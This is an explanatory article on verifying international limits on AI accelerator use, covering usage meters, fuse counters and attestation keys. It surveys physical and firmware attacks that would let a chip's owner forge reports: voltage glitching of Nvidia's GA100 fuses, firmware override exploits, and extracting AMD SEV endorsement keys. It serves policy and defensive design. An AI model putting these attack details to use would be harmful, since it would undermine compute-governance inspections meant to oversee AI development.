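# Physical attacks on the usage meters and attestation keys of AI accelerators

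## How a chip could prove it was not used, and how that proof can be attacked

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Developers train the largest models on very many accelerators at once, and a few companies control their manufacture. A state can also count, seal and ship accelerators, which it cannot do with data or algorithms. Policy researchers have therefore proposed agreements between states that would limit how much accelerators may be used. To check compliance from a distance, inspectors would rely on usage meters and attestation. A usage meter is a counter on or beside the chip that records power-on time or operations. Attestation is a report about the chip's identity and state that the chip signs with a secret key. A state that wanted to break the agreement would possess the chips,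 and could try to tamper with the meter or the key in a laboratory.

Suppose two states have agreed to keep a stock of accelerators idle, and the state holding them, the host state, has to move one chip from site A to site B. Inspectors watch both sites but not the road between them. When the chip leaves site A, its meter shows 9,314 powered-on hours, and the chip signs a report with that figure. Six days later, at site B, the inspectors request a new report, which also shows 9,314 hours. Running the chip for the whole journey would have added 144 hours, so the inspectors conclude that nobody switched it on.

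Proving that a chip was not used requires fairly little of a meter. Any increase in the reading is a breach, so the meter does not have to distinguish training a model from running a weather simulation.

### The number, the logic and the key

The inspectors' conclusion depends on a stored number, on the logic that raises and reads it, and on the key that signs the report.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the number in a monotonic counter, a store whose value can rise but never fall and which survives a loss of power. Such a counter is hard to build because flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, is slow to write and wears out, so a chip cannot update it at every operation. The chip could keep the running count in fast memory, which is erased at power-off, and copy it to flash once an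 hour. But an owner could then cut the power after fifty-nine minutes, restart the chip, and repeat this all day without the stored count rising. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor with enough charge for one last copy when the supply fails. They also mention rounding the count up at every start, but an honest chip would then arrive at site B with a slightly higher figure than it left with, and the inspectors would have to allow for that. A third option is to burn one fuse per unit, which permanently records the count. They think this practical only for rare events such as licence activations. But switching on a data-centre chip is also fairly rare, and a count of power-ups might be all that the inspectors need for the journey from A to B.

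Accelerators already contain usage counters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, notes that Nvidia's H100 tracks floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, link traffic and power. These performance counters are meant for debugging and tuning, and users can reset them. A treaty meter would have to be protected from the user, and so would the path that carries its count to the signing circuit, because a valid signature does not make a corrupted count correct. O'Gara and colleagues also see a case for metering several quantities at once, because a forger would then have to falsify all of them consistently.

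The chip signs its report with a private key, and inspectors can check the signature remotely with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. To stop the host state from recording a report at site A and replaying it at site B, inspectors send a new random number with each request, and the chip includes that number in what it signs. O'Gara and colleagues propose that each chip generate its own key pair, so that the private key never exists anywhere else, and that a registry list the public keys.

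A host state that has used the chip on the road and still wants to show 9,314 hours has five courses open to it:

- lower the stored number after use;
- stop the counting during use;
- leave the true number in place and make the chip misread it for the report;
- copy the key out and sign a false report on an ordinary computer;
- present a report from another chip that really did stay idle.

To stop the count, the host state must keep it stopped for the whole journey. A false reading needs to last only an instant, but the true number stays in the chip, so the host state must falsify the reading again at every later inspection for as long as the agreement lasts. A copied key works for the life of the chip. Presenting another chip's report works only if the inspectors cannot tie a key to a particular piece of silicon. If they hold the registry and demand an answer from every key in it, the idle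 chip's signature will not match the used chip's entry, and the host state will have to copy keys instead.

People have used the simpler of these methods to defeat counters for decades. In the chapter *Tamper Resistance* of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson (2020) describes how early chip cards received the voltage for writing to their memory through a separate contact. Some cardholders covered the contact with sticky tape so that the card could no longer write, and the units on certain payphone cards never ran out. Manufacturers then moved the voltage generator inside the chip, but a laser shot can destroy it.

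One way to lower a stored count is to restore an old copy of the memory that holds it. In 2016, Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University did this to an iPhone 5c, which locks after ten wrong PINs. He unsoldered the memory chip, copied it, and restored the old contents after every few guesses, which erased the record of the failures. The memory was encrypted with a key inside the processor, but this did not prevent the attack because he never needed to read the data. A usage meter that keeps its count in a separate memory chip would have the same weakness unless the accelerator could recognise an old copy.

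### How an attacker disturbs or reads a chip

The cost of a physical attack depends largely on how far into the chip the attacker has to go. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor note that the features on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip, so an attacker can work on a board with a soldering iron and a microscope but needs far more expensive machines to attack a chip. They count glitches and passively measuring power use as board-level attacks, since the attacker handles only the chip's pins and surroundings.

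To see how a glitch works, consider how a digital chip keeps time. At each tick of its clock, small memory cells (registers) release the values they hold. Logic gates compute new values from these, and at the next tick the following registers store the results. A result must arrive slightly before that tick, by a margin that engineers call the setup time. So for every path through the chip:

clock period ≥ register delay + logic delay + setup time

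Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a brief dip in the supply can make a signal arrive too late. On a chip with a clock period of 1 nanosecond, a path that normally needs 0.8 nanoseconds finishes in time. If a dip makes it take 30% longer, it needs 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 nanoseconds. The clock then ticks 0.04 nanoseconds too early and the register stores a wrong value, perhaps the one left over from the previous step. A path that normally needs 0.6 nanoseconds takes 0.78 in the same dip and still delivers the right result, so a glitch can upset one decision and leave the rest of the chip running.

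A clock glitch violates the same condition by shortening the clock period. If the attacker cuts one period to 0.7 nanoseconds, the 0.8-nanosecond path fails without any change in voltage. For an electromagnetic glitch, the attacker holds a small coil close to the package and pulses it. The pulse induces stray currents in the chip's wiring, which are stronger in one region than in others.

A wrong value matters when the chip uses it to decide whether a fuse has blown, whether firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) carries a valid signature, or whether to add one to a counter. The 2026 voltage attack on the fuses of Nvidia's GA100 accelerator is of this kind. The voltage dip usually leaves no mark on the silicon, so an inspector could at best find traces of the attacker's wiring on the board. Harrison and colleagues recommend that designers repeat critical reads with random delays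 in between, and filter the supply and reset lines inside the chip. These measures make each attempt less likely to succeed, but an attacker who fails can usually try again.

Faults can also reveal a key. Anderson's example is RSA, a signature method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number N into its primes p and q. For speed, many chips compute the signature separately modulo p and modulo q, then combine the halves. If a fault spoils only the second half, the faulty signature and the correct one still agree modulo p. Their difference is a multiple of p but not of q, so its greatest common divisor with N is p. An attacker therefore needs only one faulty signature to find the key. This calculation does not work on the H100's identity key, which is an elliptic-curve key, but researchers have found fault attacks on elliptic-curve signatures too.

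Light lets an attacker target faults more precisely. In 2002 Anderson and Skorobogatov reported that a photographic flashgun mounted on a microscope could make chosen transistors conduct, and they soon moved on to lasers. The attacker must first remove the chip's package (decapsulation). Layers of metal wiring cover the front of modern chips, so the light has to enter through the back, at an infrared wavelength that passes through silicon. For transistors smaller than about 65 nanometres, the attacker must also grind the silicon down until it is a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. According to Anderson, laser faults still worked on 28-nanometre chips, although the spot was about a micrometre wide and so covered more than its target. Because these attacks require opening the package, they leave traces that an inspector can look for.

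Microprobing puts fine needles on the chip's internal wires to read or force signals. Unless the designers have masked the computation, a recording from a single wire of the internal data bus is enough to reconstruct a key. Where the wires are too small or lie under a protective mesh, the attacker drills down to them and builds contacts for the needles with a focused ion beam (FIB), a machine that cuts and deposits material with a precision of tens of nanometres. FIBs are common in materials laboratories. Anderson put the rent at about a hundred dollars an hour and thought skilled reverse engineers were scarcer than the machines.

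An attacker with such machines can strip a chip layer by layer and see under a microscope which fuses have blown, but this destroys the chip. That might not matter to a thief who only wants a secret. The host state in the example wants a working accelerator with a false record, so the key of a destroyed chip is of little use to it unless it also has undeclared chips that need an identity.

Passive attacks measure a chip without disturbing it. A chip's power consumption varies with the data it handles. In 1998 Paul Kocher announced a way to extract keys from these variations, and every smartcard then on the market turned out to be highly vulnerable to it. Transistors also emit a few infrared photons when they switch. In 2009 Skorobogatov found that a light detector sold to amateur astronomers could pick up enough of these photons to reveal a chip's encryption keys. Anderson had advised on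 that chip's protections in 2001, and they were meant to stop every attack the designers knew about at the time. Harrison and colleagues divide side channels into those that leak a key after very few measurements and those that need many thousands of operations. To counter the second kind, they advise that a chip use its long-lived keys only to answer signed requests that nobody can replay. Under a treaty, these requests would presumably come from the inspectors.

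An interposer is a device placed between two components, outside the chip, to read or alter the traffic between them. Pay-television pirates used one in the 1990s to discard the operator's cancellation messages before they reached the subscriber card. Similarly, an interposer between an accelerator and an external meter could discard the instruction to count. The usual defense is to encrypt and authenticate the traffic. TEE.fail, which produced forged attestations without opening any chip, shows that the encryption has to be done well on every component involved.

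### An attacker who owns the chips

Most work on chip security assumes that a device's owner wants it to be secure, but here the owner is the attacker. Pay-television broadcasters faced the same problem with customers who had the cards at home, and Anderson credits that fight with much of the progress in both attack and defence. Designers also learned from it to give every device its own key. Many pay-TV cards shared one secret, so pirates who broke a single card could sell counterfeits in quantity, whereas the secret in a bank card gives access to only one account.

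The host state has three advantages over a pirate: time alone with the chips, a failure-analysis laboratory, and spare chips to practise on. Semiconductor firms use such laboratories to find out why a chip has failed, and the same instruments can inspect or alter a working circuit. Accelerators break down in ordinary use, so a state with a large stock could probably pass off a few ruined chips as normal failures.

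But the state also needs to stay undetected. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from earlier work by Aarne and others, which separates attackers who spend little and fear discovery, attackers who spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught, and attackers who do not care who knows. A state that has signed an agreement and wants to keep its benefits belongs in the middle, "covertly adversarial" group. Ansari also ranks a state with such a laboratory as the most capable kind of opponent.

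The number of chips it must alter also constrains the host state. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as a typical figure for training a frontier system, so falsifying one meter gains the state almost nothing. Suppose it wants to use 10,000 chips in secret. If opening and altering each chip took a day on one of ten machines, the work would last 1,000 days. If a glitch took ten minutes of a technician's time per chip, ten technicians would finish in about 21 working days. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a quick attack from outside the chip is more alarming than a sophisticated one with an ion beam.

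Protective measures come in three types, which people often confuse. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if it raises the cost of an attack beyond the budgets of some, but not all, relevant attackers. For example, a silicon carbide coating forces the operator of an ion beam to work slowly. A tamper-evident measure doesn't stop an attack but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply. Military couriers, for example, once carried paper keys in containers that showed whether they had been opened. A tamper-responding measure responds to an attack it detects, usually by erasing keys. In 1995, the chipmaker STM laid a sensor line across the surface of its smartcard chips, which overwrote their keys if they detected a break in the line.

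That smartcard could detect the break only when it had power, and Anderson calls it straightforward to attack a shield without power. A chip shipped in a crate from site A to site B has no power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest batteries, a power supply throughout shipment, or an enclosure whose physical irregularities the chip uses to derive its key, so that drilling through the wall destroys the key without a battery. Cold during shipment can also trigger a tamper response. An attacker can use cold to preserve the contents of a memory after power-off, so the better devices treat low temperature as an attack, but aircraft holds can fall to −40 °C. Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay and found them dead on arrival. An inspector who received a dead accelerator would have to decide whether tampering or cold had disabled it.

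Ansari argues that an agreement should aim for tamper evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A state might still break its own chips, but it would leave evidence for inspectors to find. This seems right for attacks with lasers, needles and ion beams. But a voltage glitch or a recording of power use may leave no trace on the chip, so the meter has to resist those attacks.

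### What Nvidia's chips can attest today

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already have much of the signing machinery. The company introduced it with the H100 for confidential computing, which lets customers process data on somebody else's server without the operator being able to read it. In its white paper on the H100, Nvidia states that it burns a unique private key into the fuses of each chip, keeps the matching public key, and destroys all copies of the private key during manufacture. This is reasonable for a cloud customer, but a key generated on the chip would suit a treaty better. With Nvidia's method, copies of the private key once existed, and both sides have to take the manufacturer's word that none survived. A host state caught with a raised count could claim that somebody with a copy had forged the report. Manufacturers' copies can be stolen. According to documents leaked by Edward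 Snowden, the British agency GCHQ obtained the keys of millions of phone SIM cards from their manufacturer, Gemalto.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the rest of the scheme on an H100, largely by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip, since most of the firmware is closed. When the chip starts, each boot stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next before running it. The chip then combines a secret stored in its fuses with measurements of the firmware to derive an attestation key, and certifies this key with the identity key, which is also in the fuses. Anyone who read the identity key out of the fuses could therefore certify an attestation key they had made themselves.

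The verifier, which plays the role of the inspector, sends a random number of at least 128 bits and gets back a signed report that contains it. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements in the report with reference values that Nvidia publishes. A site without an internet connection can verify locally, but its revocation list may be outdated.

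Nvidia's attestation report has 64 records, each containing version information and a cryptographic hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration setting. The report establishes that the chip is a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware, but it does not record how much the chip has been used. The existing performance counters would not fill this gap, because Nvidia disables them in full confidential mode, where they could reveal what a customer's program is doing. The owner decides whether that mode is on, so a treaty meter would have to run in every mode, including those in which Nvidia makes no security promises.

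*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the August 2025 version of the company's white paper, lists software attacks, replay attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as an interposer on a bus, among the threats that confidential computing addresses, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Gu and colleagues place decapsulation and the probing of internal connections in the excluded group, and explain that dense, multi-layer packaging makes such work difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That is less of an obstacle for a state with a warehouse of GPUs than for a thief with one, because the state can ruin some and try again. A voltage glitch requires no decapsulation and is not an interposer, so it is hard to say whether it counts as basic or sophisticated.

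Confidential computing has spread in 2026. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* page lists three generations of GPU that support it, Hopper, Blackwell and the new Rubin, and offers protection across a whole rack with the Vera Rubin NVL72 system. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same server with the protection on and off. They found a performance loss of about 1 to 3% when a well-configured system runs language models, and 10 to 13% in training on eight GPUs. The slowdown is therefore a weak objection to leaving attestation permanently on, at least for running models. However, they measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure, so their result doesn't show whether a determined owner could break the attestation.

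In April 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the grade for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Ansari judged that reusing existing performance counters would be the cheapest approach but the weakest against an adversary. Ansari also cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. On that estimate, a programme begun in April 2026 would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034.

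## The 2026 voltage attack on the fuses of Nvidia's GA100

On 10 November 2026 a researcher who writes under the name Kate published a way to change the fuse settings of Nvidia's GA100 chip years after it left the factory. The GA100 is best known from the A100, the accelerator that Nvidia sold before the H100. It has no usage meter, and Kate wanted more memory and speed. But fuses are the obvious place to store a usage count that must never decrease, and this attack is probably the closest public test of what an accelerator's owner can do to them.

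### A cheap card with an expensive chip

A fuse on a chip is a tiny conductor that a strong current permanently alters. The GA100 has 16,384 of them (Antipov, 2026, *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA*). Nvidia needs them partly because large dies rarely come out perfect, and the GA100 is large, with an area of 826 square millimetres and 54.2 billion transistors (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB*). By blowing fuses, Nvidia can switch off a die's defective parts and sell the rest. It also switches off working parts to make cheaper products from the same design. Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, counts almost 20 products with a GA100.

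The CMP 170HX, a card that Nvidia launched in September 2021 for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, uses the GA100 die. The die has 128 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks that do the arithmetic. Nvidia leaves 108 of them active in an A100 and 70 in the mining card. The two cards differ most in memory. Ernicke's *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* describes five memory stacks beside the die that hold 80 GB in total, of which buyers of the 8 GB version can use only 8 GB.

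When the card starts, a circuit called the fuse controller senses which fuses have blown and passes the result to the rest of the chip. Some fuses hold settings that prevent anyone from blowing more fuses after Nvidia has finished. Kate built a small circuit board around an ordinary microcontroller to lower the chip's supply voltage for an instant during start-up. Most of these dips do nothing useful. Kate distinguishes three results, one of which she labels "All fuses sensed as zero". She wanted the result she calls the Goldilocks glitch, in which the controller misreads its protection settings but the chip keeps running, so the operator can blow more fuses.

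A blown fuse is permanent for practical purposes, so a careful designer makes every blown fuse tighten a restriction. An attacker who can blow fuses can then only lock the chip down further. Kate found that Nvidia had broken this rule on the GA100, where blowing certain fuses relaxes restrictions. Without that mistake, write access to the fuses would have been much less useful to an attacker.

Kate estimates that finding a working voltage dip takes between one and 48 hours per card, with the card restarting repeatedly. Antipov adds that the right settings differ from chip to chip and that wrong ones can damage the chip. Ernicke also warns that a mistake can ruin the card. None of them gives a failure rate, which would matter to a state planning to treat thousands of chips.

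Of the ten 8 GB cards Kate examined, nine turned out to have 80 GB of working memory and the tenth had 64 GB. She checked the memory with synthetic tests and by running language models on it. The cards also gained SMs, with 120 to 126 active in the end, depending on the die. Ten cards are a small sample, as Ernicke notes, and nobody can tell from them whether Nvidia disabled a given part because it was faulty or because it wanted a cheaper product.

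In a test of 16-bit arithmetic (FP16), a format common in AI, an unlocked card reached 85.9 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS), against 72.5 for a stock A100. Amir (2026) points out in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that the claim to beat an A100 rests on this single benchmark. The gain is plausible because the card had 124 active SMs, 15% more than an A100's 108, which accounts for most of the 18% difference in speed. The test measures raw multiplication and addition, so it does not show that the card would train a model 18% faster.

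These numbers would matter to an agreement on accelerators even without usage meters. Inspectors who valued a CMP 170HX by its data sheet would have recorded 8 GB and 70 SMs, but its owner could have turned it into something close to an A100 at home. If a treaty relies on fuses to keep a chip weak, inspectors have to count everything on the die, including what the fuses disable.

Kate told Nvidia's product security team about the flaw before publishing, and she published after another researcher had independently found it. Antipov reports that she notified Nvidia but mentions no reply from the company. A driver update cannot easily repair a circuit that misreads fuses, so existing GA100s will probably stay vulnerable. If two people outside Nvidia found the flaw separately, a state laboratory could presumably have found it too, and would have had no reason to disclose it.

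### What the software unlocks left behind

Jon Pry of Arizona State University removed many of these cards' limits before Kate did, in June 2026, without touching the hardware. *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (King of Computer Media, 2026) describes his method. The GPU contains a small security processor whose Nvidia-signed firmware reads the fuses and enforces their settings. Pry found a memory error in one of the signed programs and used it to take control at the processor's highest privilege level. His code left the fuses unchanged and wrote to the override registers, which take precedence over them.

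The override registers sit in a part of the chip that stays powered through an ordinary reset, so the new values survive a driver restart. Unlike fuses, registers lose their contents without power, so cutting the supply completely would presumably restore the factory settings and remove the evidence.

Petri Krohn presented another software route at a conference in Darmstadt in September. The attack began with a guess at the key that Nvidia uses to encrypt the test versions of its firmware (Krohn 2026, *FACEB13D exploit*). It opened 64 GB of memory, which Krohn took to be all the usable memory on the card.

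Pry listed several limits that he had found no way around in software, though he did not claim that they were unbreakable. He could not raise the card's link to its host computer (PCIe) to the third generation of that standard. Nvidia had also left out the capacitors for 12 of the link's 16 lanes, and replacing them required soldering. The memory's built-in error correction stayed off. By November, Kate's glitch had restored the fourth generation of PCIe and unlocked the last 16 GB of memory on most cards and the disabled SMs. To restore NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, Kate had to modify the board further and bypass a firmware check.

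Krohn and Kate disagree about where the limits come from. Krohn's group ran different versions of the mining card's firmware on an A100 engineering sample and concluded that the firmware alone imposed the limits on speed and memory. But the experiment shows only that the firmware can impose such limits on a die whose fuses allow more. The mining card's own fuses could impose further limits. The later results fit a combination in which firmware holds back the first 64 GB and fuses hold back the rest.

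### If the fuses held a usage count

No accelerator is known to keep a usage count in fuses, so anything the GA100 implies about such a counter is inference. Encouragingly, Kate only added blown fuses, and nothing published so far shows anyone restoring one on this chip. Kate states that a blown fuse cannot be unblown in an economically feasible way, which leaves open the possibility that a state could do it regardless of expense. A laboratory with an ion beam might try to rebuild the conductor, but it would have to do so one fuse at a time and leave the die working.

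The meter benefits from this only if counting never requires restoring a blown fuse. An ordinary binary counter doesn't work, because going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) turns three ones back into zeros. Blowing one fuse per unit, an option that O'Gara and colleagues mention, avoids the problem. At one fuse per hour, the chip in the earlier example would have used 9,314 fuses, or 57% of all the fuses on a GA100. At one fuse per day it would have used a manageable 388, but a coarser unit gives the host state more time to cut the power before the next fuse blows.

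With such a count, an attacker who gains Kate's power to blow any fuse can only raise the total, which makes them appear to have used the chip more than they did. The GA100 also shows how a designer could lose this advantage. If the chip had a fuse that turned off the meter for factory testing, or one that marked a group of fuses as damaged and switched the chip to a spare group, blowing either could hide the true count. The designer would have to check that no combination of extra blown fuses can lower the reported count.

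Nothing in a running chip uses the fuse directly. The controller senses the fuse, a register holds the result, and firmware acts on the register. People have interfered at each step: Kate disturbed the sensing, Pry rewrote the registers, and Krohn's group attacked the firmware. Years earlier, security researchers used a voltage glitch to re-enable a factory boot program that fuses had disabled on an Nvidia chip in Tesla's Autopilot, then extracted decryption keys. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) reports that laser pulses restored debugging access on a much smaller chip, Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller, although its permanent settings forbade it. The pulses changed two bits in the live register.

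So the report could be false even if the usage count in the fuses were accurate. How useful a false reading is to the host state depends on how precisely it can control the reading. Suppose that, on the journey from site A to site B, the host state ran the chip the whole way, so that 9,458 fuses have blown. A dip that made the controller sense every fuse as zero would produce a report of zero hours, which no inspector would believe after recording 9,314 at site A. To hide the 144 hours of use on the journey, the host state would need exactly 144 blown fuses to read as intact and all the others to read correctly. Disturbing the whole chip's supply is a very imprecise way to do that. If the designers also had the chip read its identity key from fuses at the same moment, the same dip would probably corrupt the key and the signature would fail.

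Rewriting the register would be much easier, because software can put any number there. On this point Pry's method is more worrying for a meter than Kate's. It leaves no solder on the board, and once it works on one chip it should work on every chip with the same firmware. Pry's paper warns, according to King of Computer Media, that the same class of firmware is the root of trust for confidential computing on the H100 and Blackwell GPUs. However, Pry demonstrated the flaw on the GA100, and Nvidia can fix firmware but not a fuse controller. A meter's signing circuit should therefore sense the fuses afresh for every report, and the count should have no override register.

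The host state might do best to leave the old count alone and stop the chip from adding to it. Kate's dip works at start-up, when a counter of power-ups would also run. One well-placed fault might make the chip skip the step that blows the next fuse. The state could then run the chip for six days, take off the wiring, and deliver it to site B with the old count still in the fuses and the register, and a valid signature on that count. A meter that also counted hours would be harder to cheat in this way, since one fault would not be enough.

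Repeated checks that the new fuse has blown, of the kind Harrison and colleagues advise, would make the attack less likely to succeed but would not rule it out, because a fault could upset each check. It might be better to avoid a yes-or-no decision altogether, for instance by making the key that decrypts the chip's firmware depend on the new count. A chip that had failed to blow its fuse would then have the wrong key and could not start. Nobody seems to have built this for an accelerator, and it would need a way to recover chips whose fuses failed to blow for reasons other than an attack.

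### Time, money and marks

Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, puts the cost of Kate's glitch board at about $8 to $10. The mining card, which attackers could practise on, cost $250 at the time of the software unlock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*. By November it cost $2,500, compared with $20,000 for an A100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*. A laboratory that wanted to attack A100s could have learned most of what it needed on discarded mining cards, because both products use the same die, which includes the fuse controller. Any manufacturer that sells a weaker product with the same chip as a metered accelerator gives attackers the same help.

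The search takes one to 48 hours per card. At 24 hours, a rough middle, ten benches would need about 1,000 days to get through 10,000 cards, which is no faster than the ion-beam attack imagined earlier. But the search runs by itself and each board costs at most $10, so the state could build 1,000 of them for at most $10,000, plus the computers to host the cards, and finish in ten days. The soldering would then be the slow part. At an hour per card, 100 technicians would need about 12 working days. A state could run a workshop this large, and the main difficulty might be keeping so many people quiet.

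Better search methods could shorten the 48-hour wait. *Hardware voltage glitching with success in seconds* (Laskov, 2026) summarises work by researchers at the test-equipment company Keysight, whose program uses the results of earlier attempts to choose each new one. On a small microcontroller, it found a fault that can expose an encryption key in about three to five seconds, and one that made the chip accept a wrong password in 34 to 142 seconds. An accelerator is a far larger chip, and the search will stay slower if every attempt needs a restart, as Kate's did, but it would be unwise to rely on it continuing to take 48 hours.

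The variation between chips is perhaps a greater problem for the host state. It has to find the settings on the same chip it wants to use, and a two-day search takes up a third of a six-day journey. A state that held the chips before the agreement began could search then. Inspectors could prevent this for newly made chips by sealing them at the factory.

Some chips have glitch detectors, circuits that respond to an abnormal supply or clock by resetting the chip or raising an alarm. The RP2350 has several, and Ledger Donjon got past its protections with a laser, using about $250,000 of equipment and preparation that damaged the package. An earlier attack on the same chip was cheaper. Bits and Bytes Security's *Reproducing the RP2350 OTP Power Glitch Attack* (2026) repeats a method by Aedan Cullen, who disturbed the supply of the memory that holds the permanent settings. A detector on the main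 supply may miss a disturbance on another supply. There seems to be no public description of glitch detectors in Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell or Rubin accelerators, and nobody appears to have published Kate's attack on any of them. Whether the H100's fuse controller has the same weakness is an open question, which matters because the H100 keeps its identity key in fuses. Before relying on a fuse-based meter, the parties to an agreement would need Nvidia to answer this question or their own laboratories to try the attack.

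Kate's method leaves marks on the board. According to Antipov, she attached two wires and altered a connection to the voltage regulator. Cullen's attack on the RP2350 required cutting one of the board's copper tracks. A host state could remove the wires and repair the connection before an inspection, but under magnification the solder joints would look different from the factory's, especially when compared with a photograph of the same board from site A. But a legitimate repair can leave similar marks, so the inspectors would want a record of every repair.

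The fuses that Kate blew are a more durable trace. Nvidia's management software lists her cards under the generic name "NVIDIA Graphics Device", and the benchmark found 124 active SMs, more than any retail A100 has. An inspector could spot such changes by comparing each chip's fuses with the factory's record, provided the chip reported its fuses accurately during the check. An attack that only stopped a meter from counting would change no fuses, so the inspector would have to rely on traces in the solder.

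## Endorsement keys extracted from AMD's Secure Processor

A host state that can copy a chip's signing key doesn't need to tamper with the meter, because it can sign a report containing any number. In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin showed that they could extract such keys from AMD's server processors. These are general-purpose processors, but their attestation, like the H100's, relies on a secret in the fuses, a key unique to each chip, and a chain of certificates that ends at the manufacturer.

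The keys belong to Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), a feature AMD introduced in 2016. SEV encrypts the memory of a cloud customer's virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others, so that the cloud company cannot read it. A small separate core on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, manages the encryption and signs attestation reports with what AMD calls an endorsement key.

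### Forty-two dollars of equipment

The Secure Processor begins by running a boot program in read-only memory, which AMD cannot change once it has made the chip. This program loads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard, checks that its hash (a short fingerprint) matches the one in read-only memory, and then uses the key to verify the rest of the firmware. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) defeated this check without needing a software bug. They replaced AMD's public key in the flash chip with their own and briefly lowered the supply voltage during the check. When the dip had the right timing and depth, the Secure Processor accepted their key and any firmware they had signed.

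The attack worked on three server processors, one from each generation that supported SEV at the time (Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3). It used a microcontroller that cost about $30 and a flash programmer that cost about $12. Each attempt took a little over three seconds, allowing about 1,100 attempts an hour. With well-chosen settings, about one attempt in 510 succeeded on the Zen 1 chip and one in 780 on the Zen 3 chip. Buhren and colleagues report average waits for a success of 13.5 and 46.5 minutes, although their success rates imply about 27 and 41. They also warn that successes came too unevenly to derive a reliable worst case.

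The researchers had to find the settings separately for each processor. They narrowed the range by hand in about half an hour, and an automatic search then took less than six hours to get a first success. They tested only one chip of each model, so their results don't show whether the settings for one Zen 3 chip would work on another. If every chip needs its own settings, each would take about seven hours, and a hundred benches running day and night would get through 10,000 chips in about a month.

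The researchers soldered wires to the motherboard, but a server processor sits in a socket. An attacker could therefore move the processor to a specially prepared board, extract the key, and return the processor to its original board, which would show no trace of soldering. Data-centre accelerators are usually soldered to their boards, so an attacker would have to work on a board that inspectors may later examine.

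### From one key to any number of reports

Once the researchers could run their own code on the Secure Processor, they had two ways to deceive a remote verifier. The first was to leave altered firmware running and let the chip sign reports. The reports still passed verification because they contained a measurement of the customer's virtual machine but not of the altered firmware. However, this method requires a new glitch each time the processor starts, and an inspector who opened the server might find the microcontroller inside.

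Extracting the endorsement key avoids both problems. AMD keeps its private root key secret and uses it to certify each chip's endorsement key. The chip calculates its endorsement key from a 32-byte secret in its fuses. Buhren and colleagues read out the secret and worked out the calculation from the firmware, so they could repeat it on any computer. As proof, they signed their paper's title with the extracted keys, so that anyone could check the signatures against the public keys on AMD's server.

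A host state with this ability could hide six days of use during the journey from site A to site B. It would extract the chip's secret beforehand, remove its own wiring and restore the original firmware, then run the chip during the journey. When the inspectors at site B sent their random number, a laptop would put that number into a report of 9,314 hours and sign it with the secret. The signature would be valid, and the certificates would lead back to the manufacturer. The random number would not prevent this, because the laptop can sign a fresh report each time. The state could do the same at every later inspection without touching the chip again. Inspectors who connected their own equipment directly to the chip could still see the true count, unless the state had also changed the count or put an interposer in between.

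AMD responded in 2021 that the study did not describe a remote attack. According to Windows Central's *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers*, Robert Buhren answered that an attacker need not tamper with any machine in the data centre. TechRadar's *There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors* explains that the attacker can buy a processor on the open market and extract its key, and that the keys are interchangeable. A cloud customer usually wants to know only that a report comes from some genuine AMD processor, so one extracted key can stand in for any machine's key.

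Inspectors with a registry of keys would not accept another chip's signature, so the host state would have to extract the key from every chip it wanted to use in secret. That would be much more work, but at $42 a bench the state could still afford it.

### Secrets that a whole product line shares

AMD's endorsement keys differ from chip to chip, but some secrets have to be the same in all of them. If a manufacturer distributes one encrypted firmware file, every chip needs the key to decrypt it.

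The Tegra X2, an Nvidia processor used in Tesla's Autopilot and Mercedes infotainment systems, has such keys. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes how researchers gained access to them through a program that Nvidia left in the chip so it could load test code into failed chips. The program does not check who wrote the code. Fuses disable it in the chips Nvidia sells, and the boot program reads those fuses at every start. The researchers caused a fault during that reading, and the chip opened the test program. Their first success took about eight hours of automatic search. After they narrowed the settings, a success took less than ten seconds, and usually less than two.

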